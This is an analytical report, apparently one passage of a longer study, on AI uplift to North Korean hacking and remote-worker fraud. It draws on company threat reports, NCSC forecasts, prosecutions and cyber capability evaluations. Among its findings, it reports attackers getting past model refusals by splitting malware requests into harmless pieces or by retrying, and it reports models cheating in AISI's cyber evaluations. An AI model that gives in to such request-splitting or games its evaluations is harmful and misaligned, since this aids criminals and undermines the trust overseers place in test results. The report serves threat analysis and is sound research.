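A group can gain a lot from AI without learning anything new. Google said in January 2025 that AI let hackers "move faster and at higher volume". It compared AI's role for skilled attackers to that of Metasploit and Cobalt Strike, ready-made toolkits that both security testers and criminals use. A good team could write its own versions, but the toolkits are popular because they save so much work.

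The size of such a gain depends on how much of the work AI can speed up. To use invented figures, suppose a team spends 30 percent of its time on translation, research and debugging, and a chatbot halves that time. Each operation then takes 85 percent as long, so the team can run about 18 percent more of them. Even if the chatbot made those tasks ten times faster, the team could run only about 37 percent more, because the other 70 percent of the work would take just as long.

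Adding AI to existing methods probably increases hackers' output moderately, and their income by less if the extra targets are poorer. That gain isn't negligible, but it would be very hard for outsiders to detect. None of the three companies published an estimate of how much time the hackers had saved.

OpenAI asked whether its models offered anything beyond what was publicly available, but that comparison can also miss skills that are common elsewhere and scarce in North Korea. To write a polite message in Spanish asking to reschedule a meeting, for example, a North Korean team without a Spanish speaker would have needed to find and pay one, or use a translation website and hope that the target didn't notice the awkward phrasing.

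Google thought the Spanish messages showed how AI can help hackers overcome language barriers and reach more people. This may be the most valuable help described in the five sets of findings, because North Korean thefts usually begin with a conversation. It would still count as "no novel capability" under the companies' test.

### Accounts that nobody catches

The companies could only report on users they had identified. In the February 2024 investigation, Microsoft started from servers and other infrastructure it already knew the groups used, and shared its leads with OpenAI. A year later, OpenAI relied on a tip to find the North Korean accounts. Google looked for activity by groups it was already tracking. These methods work well for known hackers who reuse their equipment, but they will miss a careful operator on a new connection.

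They will also miss a hacker who uses another company's model. Google found that members of Kimsuky had visited several public chatbots and image generators, but could not tell what they used them for. OpenAI's October 2025 cases included Chinese-speaking hackers who asked ChatGPT how to automate more of their phishing with DeepSeek, a Chinese model. OpenAI could not confirm whether they had done so.

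Google saw surprisingly little use by Russian state hackers, and suggested that they might have preferred Russian products, other Western models, or models on their own computers, where no supplier could watch them. The same reasoning applies to North Korea. If its best teams were the most cautious about American services, the requests that Google and OpenAI saw came disproportionately from less careful teams, or from cautious teams' less sensitive work.

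Even when a company catches an account, it cannot see what the user does with an answer after copying it out. OpenAI said it could not independently verify what the Russian-speaking malware developer did elsewhere. It therefore had good evidence of what its models had produced, but much weaker evidence of how much the output had helped him.

Refusals have similar limits. The model refused when the same developer asked for malware directly, so he asked for separate pieces of code, each with legitimate uses, and probably assembled them himself. OpenAI called such requests a "gray zone" and said that they made up much of the threat activity it saw. Google found in January 2025 that all attempts to get around Gemini's safeguards had failed, but in November it reported that a Chinese-linked group had obtained useful help with an attack after Gemini first refused.

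An operation can also go ahead after a model refuses to help. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a case outside hacking, in which ChatGPT refused to help a user linked to Chinese law enforcement plan an online campaign against Japan's prime minister. The user's later status reports suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT.

### Who gains from each answer

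An AI company has an interest in finding that its models gave hackers nothing new, because the opposite finding would invite regulation and lawsuits. Microsoft and OpenAI also worked as partners in February 2024, so their agreement came from one joint investigation, not two separate ones. Microsoft used its announcement of the findings to promote its own AI security product.

A company's business interests may also affect what it chooses to report. OpenAI devoted its June 2026 threat report to Chinese accounts that had attacked American AI policy. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes one cluster that blamed data centers for higher electricity bills and another with links to accounts that spread false stories about a ChatGPT data leak. Most of the posts got little or no response. The operations were real and worth exposing, but they also concerned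 OpenAI's own business.

Critics of the companies have interests too. Security vendors sell more protection when customers are afraid, and Muncaster (2024) pointed out in *The NCSC's Artificial Intelligence Warning* that it can be hard to separate genuine threats from hype when vendors drive the discussion. Google has both interests because it sells AI models and owns the security firm Mandiant. Its November 2025 announcement led with a new phase of AI misuse but still listed UNC1069 and APT42 under productivity.

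The companies also published unflattering facts about themselves. Google disclosed that its model had given an attacker usable help. OpenAI admitted that it could not check what its users did elsewhere, and it did not reach a firm conclusion about who was behind the Korean-language accounts.

The best defense of the companies is that only they can see the requests sent to their models. OpenAI checked the Trellix campaign's malware against its own records and found no match. That check rules out only OpenAI's models, but no victim or security vendor could have done it.

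### The British assessments

The British government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) took a position between the AI companies and the more alarmed security vendors. It draws on classified intelligence as well as public and industry sources, and it uses standard terms to express how probable its judgements are. "Almost certainly" means 95 percent or more, "highly likely" 80 to 90 percent, "realistic possibility" 40 to 50 percent, and "unlikely" 25 to 35 percent.

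The NCSC published its first assessment on January 24, 2024, three weeks before Microsoft and OpenAI reported. It judged that over the next two years AI would "almost certainly increase the volume and heighten the impact of cyber attacks". Like the AI companies, it expected AI to improve existing methods. But it rated some of the gains well above negligible, as the table from the NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* shows. The scale rises from "minimal uplift" to "moderate uplift", then "uplift", then "significant uplift".

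| Task | Highly capable states | Capable states, organized crime and firms that sell hacking to states | Less-skilled hackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researching targets | Moderate uplift | Moderate uplift | Uplift |
| Social engineering, phishing and passwords | Uplift | Uplift | Significant uplift, from a low base |
| Malware and exploits | Realistic possibility of uplift | Minimal uplift | Moderate uplift, from a low base |
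| Moving through a victim's network | Minimal uplift | Minimal uplift | No uplift |
| Taking data out | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift |

The NCSC's table does not name countries. North Korea's resources fit the middle column, which covers skilled groups with some constraints. But the sanctions monitors consider its hackers nearly as sophisticated as China's and Russia's, which would put it in the first column. The choice of column matters only for malware and exploits, where the NCSC saw roughly even odds of some uplift for the strongest states and almost none for the others.

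The NCSC expected state hackers to gain most in social engineering and in handling stolen data. Much of the expected uplift was therefore in work for which North Korean groups had been short of language skills.

In its second assessment, published on May 7, 2025, the NCSC thought it highly likely that AI would increase the volume and impact of intrusions up to 2027 by improving existing methods rather than creating new kinds of threat. It thought that only highly capable states with enough money, data and expertise would get the full benefit in advanced operations, and that most other groups would almost certainly use or adapt commercial and open-source models.

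In *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, the NCSC expected the most important change to be in finding and exploiting software flaws. Attackers were already exploiting some flaws within days of their disclosure, and the NCSC judged that AI would almost certainly shorten the delay further. It called fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks unlikely before 2027 but warned that "technical surprise is likely".

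The NCSC has less commercial interest in the answer than an AI company or a security vendor, though its job includes persuading organizations to improve their defenses. The main weakness of its assessments is that they are forecasts without published cases. Outsiders cannot check the intelligence behind the forecasts. The table's ratings also have no units, so "uplift" in social engineering could mean 10 percent more victims or twice as many.

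The official tone has since become more urgent. The NCSC has issued a series of warnings. According to NI Cyber Security Centre's *How Frontier AI Is Changing Cybersecurity*, they warn of attackers finding and exploiting weaknesses more easily and quickly in the near term.

### What OpenAI maintained in 2026

In February 2026 OpenAI kept to part of its earlier position, saying that attackers typically combined AI with traditional tools such as websites and social media accounts, and sometimes used several models. It did not consider AI-generated content the decisive factor in an operation's success. Some AI-written posts got tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch got almost none, and the popularity of the account that posted them seemed to matter more than the use of AI.

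But that evidence came from scams and propaganda. The February cases also included Chinese accounts that drafted emails to American officials, but none involved a state group breaking into computers. In August, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) described a fake think tank. In October, according to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026), the company described Russian and Iranian propaganda that used AI alongside older methods. None of these 2026 cases tests whether the October 2025 conclusion about hackers still holds for newer models.

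In early 2026, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) still described productivity gains, but it also reported that hackers were increasingly building AI into their work. OpenAI's language about hacking has changed more. On October 21, 2026, it wrote in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that AI "is changing the speed, scale, and economics of cybersecurity" and that defenders had only a limited time to prepare before advanced offensive capabilities became widely available.

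## Fraudulent remote workers who rely on AI, 2025 to 2026

Most of the hackers in the AI companies' early findings used chatbots for small parts of jobs they could already do, but some of North Korea's remote workers seem to have used them for almost all of their work. These workers write code, answer emails and join meetings in a foreign language, and by 2025 AI models could do much of that for them. If AI can make up for the training and language skills North Korea lacks, it is most likely to do so in this kind of remote work.

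### How the scheme works

A team begins by creating a false identity. Its members forge documents, impersonate a real person or pay someone abroad to register accounts for them. They apply for remote jobs or bid for projects on freelance websites under that name. The worker then does the interview or pays a stand-in to appear on camera.

The company that hires the worker usually ships a laptop to the address it has on file. A helper keeps the laptop running at home while the worker controls it from China, Russia or North Korea. Investigators call a group of these laptops run by one helper a laptop farm. The wages go into the account of a helper or a shell company, and brokers later turn them into cash, often through cryptocurrency. In July 2026, several governments described most of these steps in *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers*, which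 the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) published.

The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team found that managers expect each worker to bring in at least $10,000 a month, and that the best earn up to $100,000. The government, superiors and partners take most of the money, and some workers keep as little as 5 to 10 percent. The quota looks ambitious, because a typical worker earns between $3,500 and $10,000 a month, according to 38 North's *Assessing the MSMT's DPRK IT Worker Threat Report* (2025), a review of the team's findings by a website that covers North Korea.

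The monitoring team estimates that North Korea earned $350 million to $800 million from the scheme in 2024, slightly less than in 2023. The Treasury's figure of nearly $800 million is at the top of that range. In early 2025 the team counted 1,000 to 2,000 workers abroad, most of them in China, and 450 to 1,200 more inside North Korea. In 2023 the UN panel of experts had estimated that 3,000 to 10,000 were abroad.

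These estimates do not fit together well. If 3,200 workers, the most the team's count allows, each earned $10,000 a month, they would bring in $384 million a year, barely above the bottom of the income range. Either there are many more workers than the team could confirm (it calls its count conservative), or many of them earn far more than the quota, perhaps by holding several jobs. One worker based in Laos had at least three American employers in June 2024. The income range is also so wide that AI could have raised the total by half without anyone noticing.

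### What the workers asked Claude for

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) gives the most detailed public description of how these workers use AI. Anthropic found a large number of their Claude accounts through public reporting on the scheme and more through information from partners, and banned them.

The workers used Claude at every stage. To invent an identity, they asked it for work histories, portfolios of past projects and cultural details that would make the person believable. When they applied for jobs, they had it match résumés to job descriptions and write cover letters. They used it to prepare interview answers and to get help during coding tests. Once hired, they used it to write code, work out what their managers wanted, answer colleagues' comments and write emails.

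| Type of use | Share of activity |
|---|---|
| Building the parts of websites that visitors see | 61% |
| General programming | 26% |
| Preparing for interviews | 10% |
| Programming the servers behind websites | 3% |

Anthropic judged that about 80 percent of the workers' use of Claude was consistent with holding a job. They therefore used it mainly to do the work, and much less to trick recruiters.

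Anthropic's main claim is that these workers could not have done the jobs on their own. It describes "complete dependency" on AI and says they did not appear able to write code, fix faults or communicate professionally without Claude. They needed step-by-step help with basic parts of a web page. Anthropic's simulated examples of their questions include how to use an ordinary email program and what a smiley meant.

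North Korea used to train these workers for years at institutions like Kim Il Sung University, so it could deploy only as many as it could train. Anthropic concludes that AI has "effectively removed this constraint". This would be the most important kind of uplift, because North Korea cannot easily get it by assigning more people.

The evidence suggests only that some of the users were badly underqualified. Their very basic questions are better evidence of this than their heavy use of Claude, since plenty of competent programmers let a model write their code. But Anthropic could only see workers who came to Claude for help. A well-trained engineer on the same team might have asked it for very little, or used another company's model.

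Anthropic's breakdown also has no separate category for emails or translation, so it does not show how much the workers relied on Claude for language. Anthropic could not observe the workers on the job. It cites public reporting for the claim that they held jobs at Fortune 500 companies, and gives no figures for how many employers were satisfied or how soon the workers lost their jobs.

### What OpenAI and Microsoft saw

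In June 2025 OpenAI reported that it had banned ChatGPT accounts linked to several suspected campaigns of the same kind. It couldn't determine the users' locations or nationalities, but said their behavior matched what others had attributed to North Korea. OpenAI thought the users were probably core operators and contractors whom the operators may have hired.

The core operators tried to automate writing résumés for particular job advertisements, and looked into building tools to track applications. In February, OpenAI had seen such users creating identities by hand. The operators also used ChatGPT to write advertisements for contractors and messages recruiting Americans to receive company laptops. The contractors used it to complete applications and to ask the core operators about their pay. Some of the people posing as applicants seemed to be in Africa.

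If the North Koreans were paying outsiders to help them, some of the Claude users whom Anthropic found struggling with basic tasks may have been low-paid contractors rather than people trained by North Korea. AI would still have helped the scheme by making unskilled people useful to it, but Anthropic's finding would be weak evidence about the skills of North Korea's own workers.

OpenAI said it could not assess whether the campaigns had succeeded. It also said the operators were easier to expose because they used AI at every step, which let OpenAI follow their whole process and share what it learned with other companies and the authorities.

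Microsoft calls its main cluster of North Korean remote workers Jasper Sleet. Microsoft's *Jasper Sleet* (2025) reports that the group has used AI since 2024 to improve its operations. Microsoft sees the scheme from a different position because many employers use its products for email and accounts. In March 2026 it reported that AI was helping the workers get jobs and keep them for longer, and called AI a "force multiplier", according to CyberScoop. UNITED24 Media wrote in its account of the same findings that, once hired, the workers used AI to write emails, translate messages from colleagues and generate code.

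Microsoft and Anthropic therefore agree about what AI does for a worker who already has a job. Their views are probably not fully independent, since companies in this field share leads and read each other's reports. But their evidence differs, because Anthropic was looking at its own users and Microsoft follows the workers from outside.

### How fast the scheme has grown

CrowdStrike (2026) found that incidents linked to North Korea rose by more than 130 percent in 2025 and that Famous Chollima's activity more than doubled. *ChatGPT and Gemini Gain Popularity in North Korea* (The Asia Business Daily, 2026) reports that the group tried to break into at least about 300 companies and attributes much of its activity to AI-made résumés, interview videos and identities.

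Famous Chollima includes false recruiters as well as remote workers, so the increase could have come mostly from the recruiters. A security company also counts only what it finds in its own customers' networks, so the count goes up when it gains customers or gets better at recognizing the group. After 2024, every security company was looking harder for North Korean employees.

Pindrop, which sells software for detecting fake voices and video, has a more dramatic figure. Its chief executive told Sabin that North Koreans made up 1 in 343 job applications to Pindrop's customers last year and 1 in 47 this year. By those figures, their share rose to about 7.3 times its earlier level, from 0.3 percent to 2.1 percent.

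The two numbers may not describe the same group of applicants. According to *Why Your Hiring Process is Now a Cybersecurity Vulnerability* (Shahbuddin, 2025), the first came from people who applied for Pindrop's own remote jobs. Pindrop's *Inside the DPRK Threat* attributes both numbers to the company's own hiring. *Why DPRK IT Workers Change Everything* (Halbert, 2026) attributes them to internal analyses and warns that they are not industry-wide measurements. If the chief executive was right that the second number covers customers, the ratio compares one company's applicants with those of many others and means very little.

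Pindrop may also have changed how it identifies North Koreans. In 2025 it counted applicants linked to "infrastructure or behavioral patterns" associated with the country. In 2026 it counted applicants with signs "consistent with potential" connections, which sounds looser. Investigators also had more information by then. The security company DTEX, for example, had published about 1,000 email addresses that it associated with suspected workers, so a company could recognize applicants it would have missed a year earlier.

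A few workers who each apply many times could also change the ratio a great deal. One developer job at Pindrop drew 827 applications, about 100 of them under fake identities, according to Fortune (2025). Among 827 applications, 1 in 343 would mean two or three from North Koreans, and 1 in 47 would mean about eighteen. *Extending GitLab's Findings* (Shahbuddin and Halbert, 2026) reports that the software company GitLab found a single worker with 21 false identities. If that worker had applied under all of them, one person could have produced the whole difference.

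Pindrop sells deepfake detection, so it has an interest in alarming numbers, but its staff have also published findings that don't help its sales. Shahbuddin and Halbert write that AI-generated media make up only a small share of impersonation, and that most confirmed cases came to light through other signs. Even so, one in four of the North Korean applicants in Pindrop's first analysis used a deepfake in a live interview.

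The number of North Korean applications has probably risen, but perhaps not sevenfold. Applications are also a poor guide to income, because a model that writes a résumé in a minute makes it easy to send more, and employers who see more fakes will reject more of them. Fake applicants do seem to have got into many companies. According to Pindrop, the DTEX researcher Michael Barnhart found North Korean workers at 18 of 20 mid-sized companies he sampled. That sample is small, and companies that talk to an expert on North Korean fraud may already suspect they have a problem.

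### What the workers could do without AI

The scheme's income can be broken down in much the same way as the takings from a theft:

**Income = jobs obtained × months each job lasts × monthly pay**

AI-written applications raise the first factor. Help with the daily work raises the second, which could matter more. In one American case, described below, the workers made more than $5 million from over 100 companies, or roughly $50,000 per company. At $10,000 a month, that is about five months of pay. If Claude helped a weak programmer keep a job for ten months instead of five, it would double the income from that job without the team needing another identity or laptop.

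This is the best argument that AI has made a large difference to the scheme. It fits Anthropic's finding that most of the use came from people who seemed to have jobs, and Microsoft's finding that workers were keeping their jobs longer. It also explains how AI could raise income even if the number of hires stayed the same. Measuring the effect would require records of how long the jobs lasted before and after 2023, which employers and prosecutors are most likely to have.

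However, these workers were already earning large sums before ChatGPT's release. In May 2022, six months earlier, the US government warned that individual workers could earn up to $300,000 a year and that together they made hundreds of millions of dollars. The monitoring team's estimate for 2024 is also in the hundreds of millions.

The monitoring team's case studies give a better idea of what the workers could do without AI. Chonsurim, a team in Laos, did freelance development for an American software company for eight years, up to November 2024. In the second half of 2022, several of its members worked for an American start-up, where one became a senior leader and commissioned up to $250,000 of work, which let him pass jobs to other North Koreans. To make up for the shortage of training, the team's experienced workers taught newcomers English and technical skills before going home.

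Not all of these workers were good at the job. An American finance company hired a Chonsurim member in October 2021 and soon dropped him for missing deadlines. By August 2022 he had found another job of the same kind. With a chatbot's help, someone like him might have stayed employed. Chatbots could also do some of the teaching that experienced colleagues used to do, which would let a team grow faster.

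The governments behind the July 2026 alert still said that North Korean workers "often possess high-level skills", while also warning that they were using AI more. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's claim if both describe the typical worker, but easier if the scheme has a trained core and a growing fringe of people who depend on AI.

Estimates of the workforce don't show the growth one might expect if AI had removed the training constraint by 2024. If anything, they suggest a decline. One member government of the monitoring team estimated that there were about 4,000 workers in 2021, including those at home, while the team counted between 1,450 and 3,200 in early 2025. But these estimates used different evidence, and China sent home groups of North Korean workers throughout 2024. Crackdowns may also explain why income fell that year, and it might have fallen further without AI.

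In early 2025, Russian companies had contracts to take several hundred more computer workers. If those workers arrive with little training and still earn money, the case for Anthropic's view will be much stronger.

Besides earning wages, some of the workers steal data, and Mandiant told the monitoring team that fired workers had made more extortion attempts since October 2024. A few have stolen cryptocurrency. In 2024, people who were probably remote workers took $62.5 million from the blockchain game Munchables, but they couldn't move the coins quickly and the owners got the money back. 38 North cites this case to argue that the remote workers are a separate business from the hacking units, with different skills. The help an AI model gives a remote worker in a web development job is therefore weak evidence of how much it would help TraderTraitor.

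### The people that AI does not replace

A fraudulent worker with the best available AI model still needs a believable identity, a computer in the right country and a way to receive the pay. American prosecutors have directed much of their effort at the people who provide these.

Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang, two New Jersey men, were part of a group that hosted hundreds of company laptops and used the stolen identities of more than 80 Americans, according to the Department of Justice's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*. They also set up shell companies with bank accounts to receive the remote workers' wages. One of the workers took export-controlled data from a California defense contractor.

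Christina Chapman kept laptops in her home and filled in identity forms for the workers (Fortune, 2025). Oleksandr Didenko sold them stolen identities from Ukraine (Department of Justice, *Ukrainian National Sentenced in ‘Laptop Farm’ Scheme*). Matthew Knoot and Erick Prince ran separate laptop farms (ITPro, *Two US nationals sentenced for role in prolific fake worker laptop farms*). Three more helpers were sentenced in Georgia in March 2026 (Department of Justice, 2026).

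| Helpers | What they supplied | Scale | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang | Laptop hosting, shell companies, bank accounts | Over 100 companies; more than $5 million for North Korea | 108 and 92 months in prison |
| Oleksandr Didenko | Stolen identities | 40 companies | 60 months in prison; forfeits more than $1.4 million |
| Christina Chapman | Laptop hosting, identity forms | Charged the workers $176,850 | Must forfeit $284,000 and repay her fees |
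| Matthew Knoot and Erick Prince | Laptop hosting | More than $1.2 million between them | 18 months in prison each |

More jobs mean more work for these helpers. *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms* (Greig, 2026) reports that federal agents searched more than 40 homes in Texas in September 2026 and seized 187 laptops and other devices, an average of fewer than five per home. If AI let the workers hold twice as many jobs, they would need about twice as many laptops and, unless each helper hosted more of them, another 40 homes.

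The next month prosecutors charged 14 people over the scheme (Otto, 2026, *DOJ charges 14 over a sprawling North Korean remote work scheme*). Prosecutors say that two of those charged, both Americans, helped the workers earn more than $3 million from about 70 companies. Greig could not establish whether the charges resulted from the Texas raids.

The workers also depend on other people to get paid. *US sanctions Russians, North Koreans for laundering IT worker earnings* (Greig, 2026) reports that the US Treasury sanctioned two Russians on October 28, 2026, accusing each of laundering about $3.5 million in cryptocurrency for a North Korean company. The monitoring team found that some payment platforms had shut down workers' accounts in the previous year, which delayed or blocked their wages, and AI help with code or English would not have released that money.

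Some teams have gone back to human help even in interviews, where AI video might have replaced people. Halbert reports that operations that used to refuse to appear on camera now have subcontractors do it.

These cases are a skewed sample because prosecutors charge the people they can reach. A freelancer who needs no company laptop and is paid in cryptocurrency has less use for an American helper and will seldom appear in an American court. The Wangs' case shows that the scheme depended on helpers between 2021 and 2024, but it is weaker evidence about 2026 because most of the activity took place before AI models could do a junior programmer's job. The more recent Texas raids and October sanctions suggest that the dependence has continued.

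Helpers may also be easy to replace. Ukrainian brokers sell verified accounts for very little compared with a monthly quota of $10,000, and some run more than 50 devices at once. Researchers expected the Texas raids to disrupt the scheme only briefly, according to iTnews' *US raids 40 laptop farms for North Korean IT workers*. CSIS's *Responding to the Evolution and Global Expansion of the DPRK IT Worker* reports that some workers moved on to European employers after the American crackdown.

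Someone still has to receive the laptop, but AI could also make it easier for teams that speak poor English to find new helpers. The core operators in OpenAI's cases were already using ChatGPT to write to Americans who might take in a laptop.

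## What controlled tests measure, 2025 to 2026

Nobody knows how long North Korea's remote workers would have kept their jobs without AI, because nobody can watch the same workers try. In a controlled test, researchers can compare how people do on a task with and without AI, or give the task to a model alone and see how far it gets. But the tasks must be ones they can set up and score within hours or days, which rules out spending months gaining the trust of an exchange employee.

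In most tests the model works alone. In a capture-the-flag exercise, it must break into a small, self-contained system and find a hidden piece of text, the "flag". Each exercise tests one or two skills, such as finding a flaw in a program. A cyber range is a simulated company network that takes many steps to cross, so it also tests whether the model can keep a long operation on track. These tests show roughly what a model can do for someone who contributes almost nothing. They don't measure uplift, the improvement over what an attacker could already do without AI. Studies that compare people with and without AI do measure it, but they take so long that the results often describe outdated models.

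### Security exercises

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has published tests of AI models since 2024. It grades its exercises by how much cybersecurity experience a person would need to solve them. "Apprentice" exercises require roughly one to three years, "practitioner" exercises three to ten, and "expert" exercises more than ten. The best models solved about a tenth of the apprentice exercises in early 2024 and about half by late 2025, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

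Before April 2025 no model could solve an expert-level exercise. A year later, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released only to selected users, succeeded 73 percent of the time. AISI then tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 71.4 percent, against 68.6 percent for Mythos Preview, 52.4 percent for GPT-5.4 and 48.6 percent for Claude Opus 4.7, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Mythos Preview's two scores differ by 4.4 percentage points, more than the 2.8 points between it and GPT-5.5, so these figures can't rank the top models.

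AISI also estimates the length of task that a model can finish 80 percent of the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. It estimated 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The length almost triples in a year at the slower rate and grows nearly sixfold at the faster one. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm that worked with ten security professionals, found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

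These exercises are nearly too easy to measure the best models. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest, which take an expert eight hours or more, on every attempt. AISI limits how much text a model can process per attempt, so the scores understate what an attacker with a higher limit could achieve. However, AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, so some of the successes may not reflect hacking skill.

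AI companies publish their own test results in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. In a card from the second half of 2026, Anthropic describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as having the strongest cyber capabilities of any model it had released. Mythos 5.1 substantially beat Claude Opus 5 on almost every test in the card, including one based on the Firefox browser. *Claude Fable 5*, a blog post from the training company Data Science Dojo, reports second-hand that Fable 5, released in June 2026, could find and weaponize software flaws in 88.4 percent of attempts, against 8.8 percent for Opus 4.8. Even if that is right, it doesn't show how much Fable 5 would help an attacker who might otherwise use a skilled colleague or an ordinary scanning tool.

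### A simulated company network

AISI's main cyber range, "The Last Ones", is a corporate network of about 20 machines. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

| Model | Success on expert exercises | Complete takeovers of the network |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | no figure | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.4 | 52.4% | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 68.6–73% | 3 of 10 |
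| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | no figure | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4% | 3 of 10 |

Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps in the simulated corporate network attack, and the first Mythos Preview completed 22. The later version of Mythos Preview also finished a second test, a simulated attack on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts. By the middle of 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Mythos 5 were close to completing the corporate network attack, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

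Part of the improvement comes from spending more on computing. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, which compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, found that each tenfold increase in computing improved performance by roughly the same amount, with no sign of levelling off. A long attempt cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, so even hundreds of attempts would be cheap for a state that steals hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

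Open-weight models are not far behind closed ones. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched the best closed models from four months earlier on the exercises and from almost seven months earlier on the network. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. An attempt at the network cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which did not get as far. In July British and American testers found that Kimi K3, another open-weight model, also trailed the leading American models.

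For a sanctioned group, the open-weight results may be more realistic. AISI has had the developers' filters switched off in at least some of its tests, so closed models can score higher than they would for an ordinary customer. Refusals were little obstacle with the open-weight models. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused an exercise, but a few more attempts were usually enough to get an answer.

### People with and without AI

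Few studies have measured what AI adds to a human hacker. Meta included one in its test suite *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024). The most informative so far is a randomized trial that AISI commissioned from the research institute RAND, reported in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). Between September 2025 and January 2026, the researchers asked 157 people to attempt three simulated attacks. Only half had access to AI models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers recruited novices and people with more technical skill, but no expert hackers.

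The differences between participants with and without AI were mostly not statistically significant. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for the technical group. Almost nobody finished the harder attacks, with or without AI. Novices who finished a challenge were 2.2 times as fast with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times, but those differences weren't significant either. The models refused at least one request from half of the people who had them, and 40 percent of those people had to follow up three or more times.

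The trial was too small to separate a useful gain from none, so a result that was "not significant" does not show that AI had no effect. If half of the 157 participants were novices and all the novices tried the easiest attack, each group would have had about 40 novices, and a gap of 18 points would appear by luck roughly one time in ten even if AI did nothing. Novices gained most on the opening questions, a gain that Aguirre and colleagues call "onboarding" uplift. AI seems to have helped beginners get started, or kept them from giving up, more than it helped with the rest of the attack.

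In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an agent that runs commands itself, using the newer Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. It solved every one in under an hour, for less than $20 altogether. The human participants had eight hours. The instructions given to the agent showed no real knowledge of hacking, and a person stepped in only when a process got stuck. This was not another randomized trial, and one agent saved time by using what an earlier agent had left behind. Still, the agents needed almost no human help to complete attacks that had defeated nearly all the participants months earlier.

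A contest organized by the training company Hack The Box seems to contradict the trial, because skilled people gained more from AI than beginners did. Over 72 hours, 958 human teams and 120 teams using AI agents attempted at least one of 36 challenges, according to Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*. Of the AI-assisted teams, 73 percent solved at least one challenge, against 46 percent of the others. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that elite teams with AI worked about four times as fast as those without it, while weaker teams gained less. Channel Insider's *Hack the Box* reports that mid-level teams with AI did 3.89 times better on medium-difficulty problems, and that the advantage in problems solved shrank from 3.2 times overall to 1.7 times among the top 5 percent.

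These effects are large, but the teams chose whether to use AI. People who bring a working agent to a hacking contest are probably more skilled or more motivated than those who don't, and the comparison can't separate those differences from the agent's help. The organizer also sells cybersecurity training, and Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* presents the results to companies as hiring advice. The narrower gap among the top teams is easier to trust, since the best human teams could already solve most of what the AI-assisted teams solved.

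In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025), ten professionals and several agents looked for weaknesses in a real university network of about 8,000 machines. The best agent, ARTEMIS, found nine valid flaws and outperformed nine of the ten professionals. Some versions cost $18 an hour, against $60 for a professional. ARTEMIS raised more false alarms than the professionals and struggled with programs that require a mouse. Most of the professionals did better than existing agents such as Codex, so much of ARTEMIS's advantage came from the software the researchers built around the model.

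*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) followed one beginner who used an AI agent for almost a year and compared the results with those of 29 earlier contestants. With only one participant, the study can't separate what the agent contributed from what the beginner learned during that time.

### Which stage gets cheaper

Test scores don't show which part of a real attack AI would change. Google DeepMind's *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) proposes estimating what each stage of an attack costs and asking whether a model makes the expensive stages cheaper. Ten of Google's offensive security experts estimated the work needed to repeat 13 famous attacks, including WannaCry, without AI. The researchers converted the days of labor into dollars and called a stage a bottleneck if it made up at least 10 percent of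 the total.

The table gives the average share for each stage. The last column is a simple calculation of how many more operations the same staff could run if AI did that stage without taking any of their time.

| Stage | Share of resources | Extra operations if the stage were free |
|---|---|---|
| Building the malicious tools | 35.9% | 56% |
| Researching the target | 19.2% | 24% |
| Doing what the attackers came for | 17.6% | 21% |
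| Exploiting a flaw | 9.8% | 11% |
| Delivering the attack | 8.3% | 9% |
| Controlling the machines remotely | 6.4% | 7% |
| Installing the tools | 3.2% | 3% |

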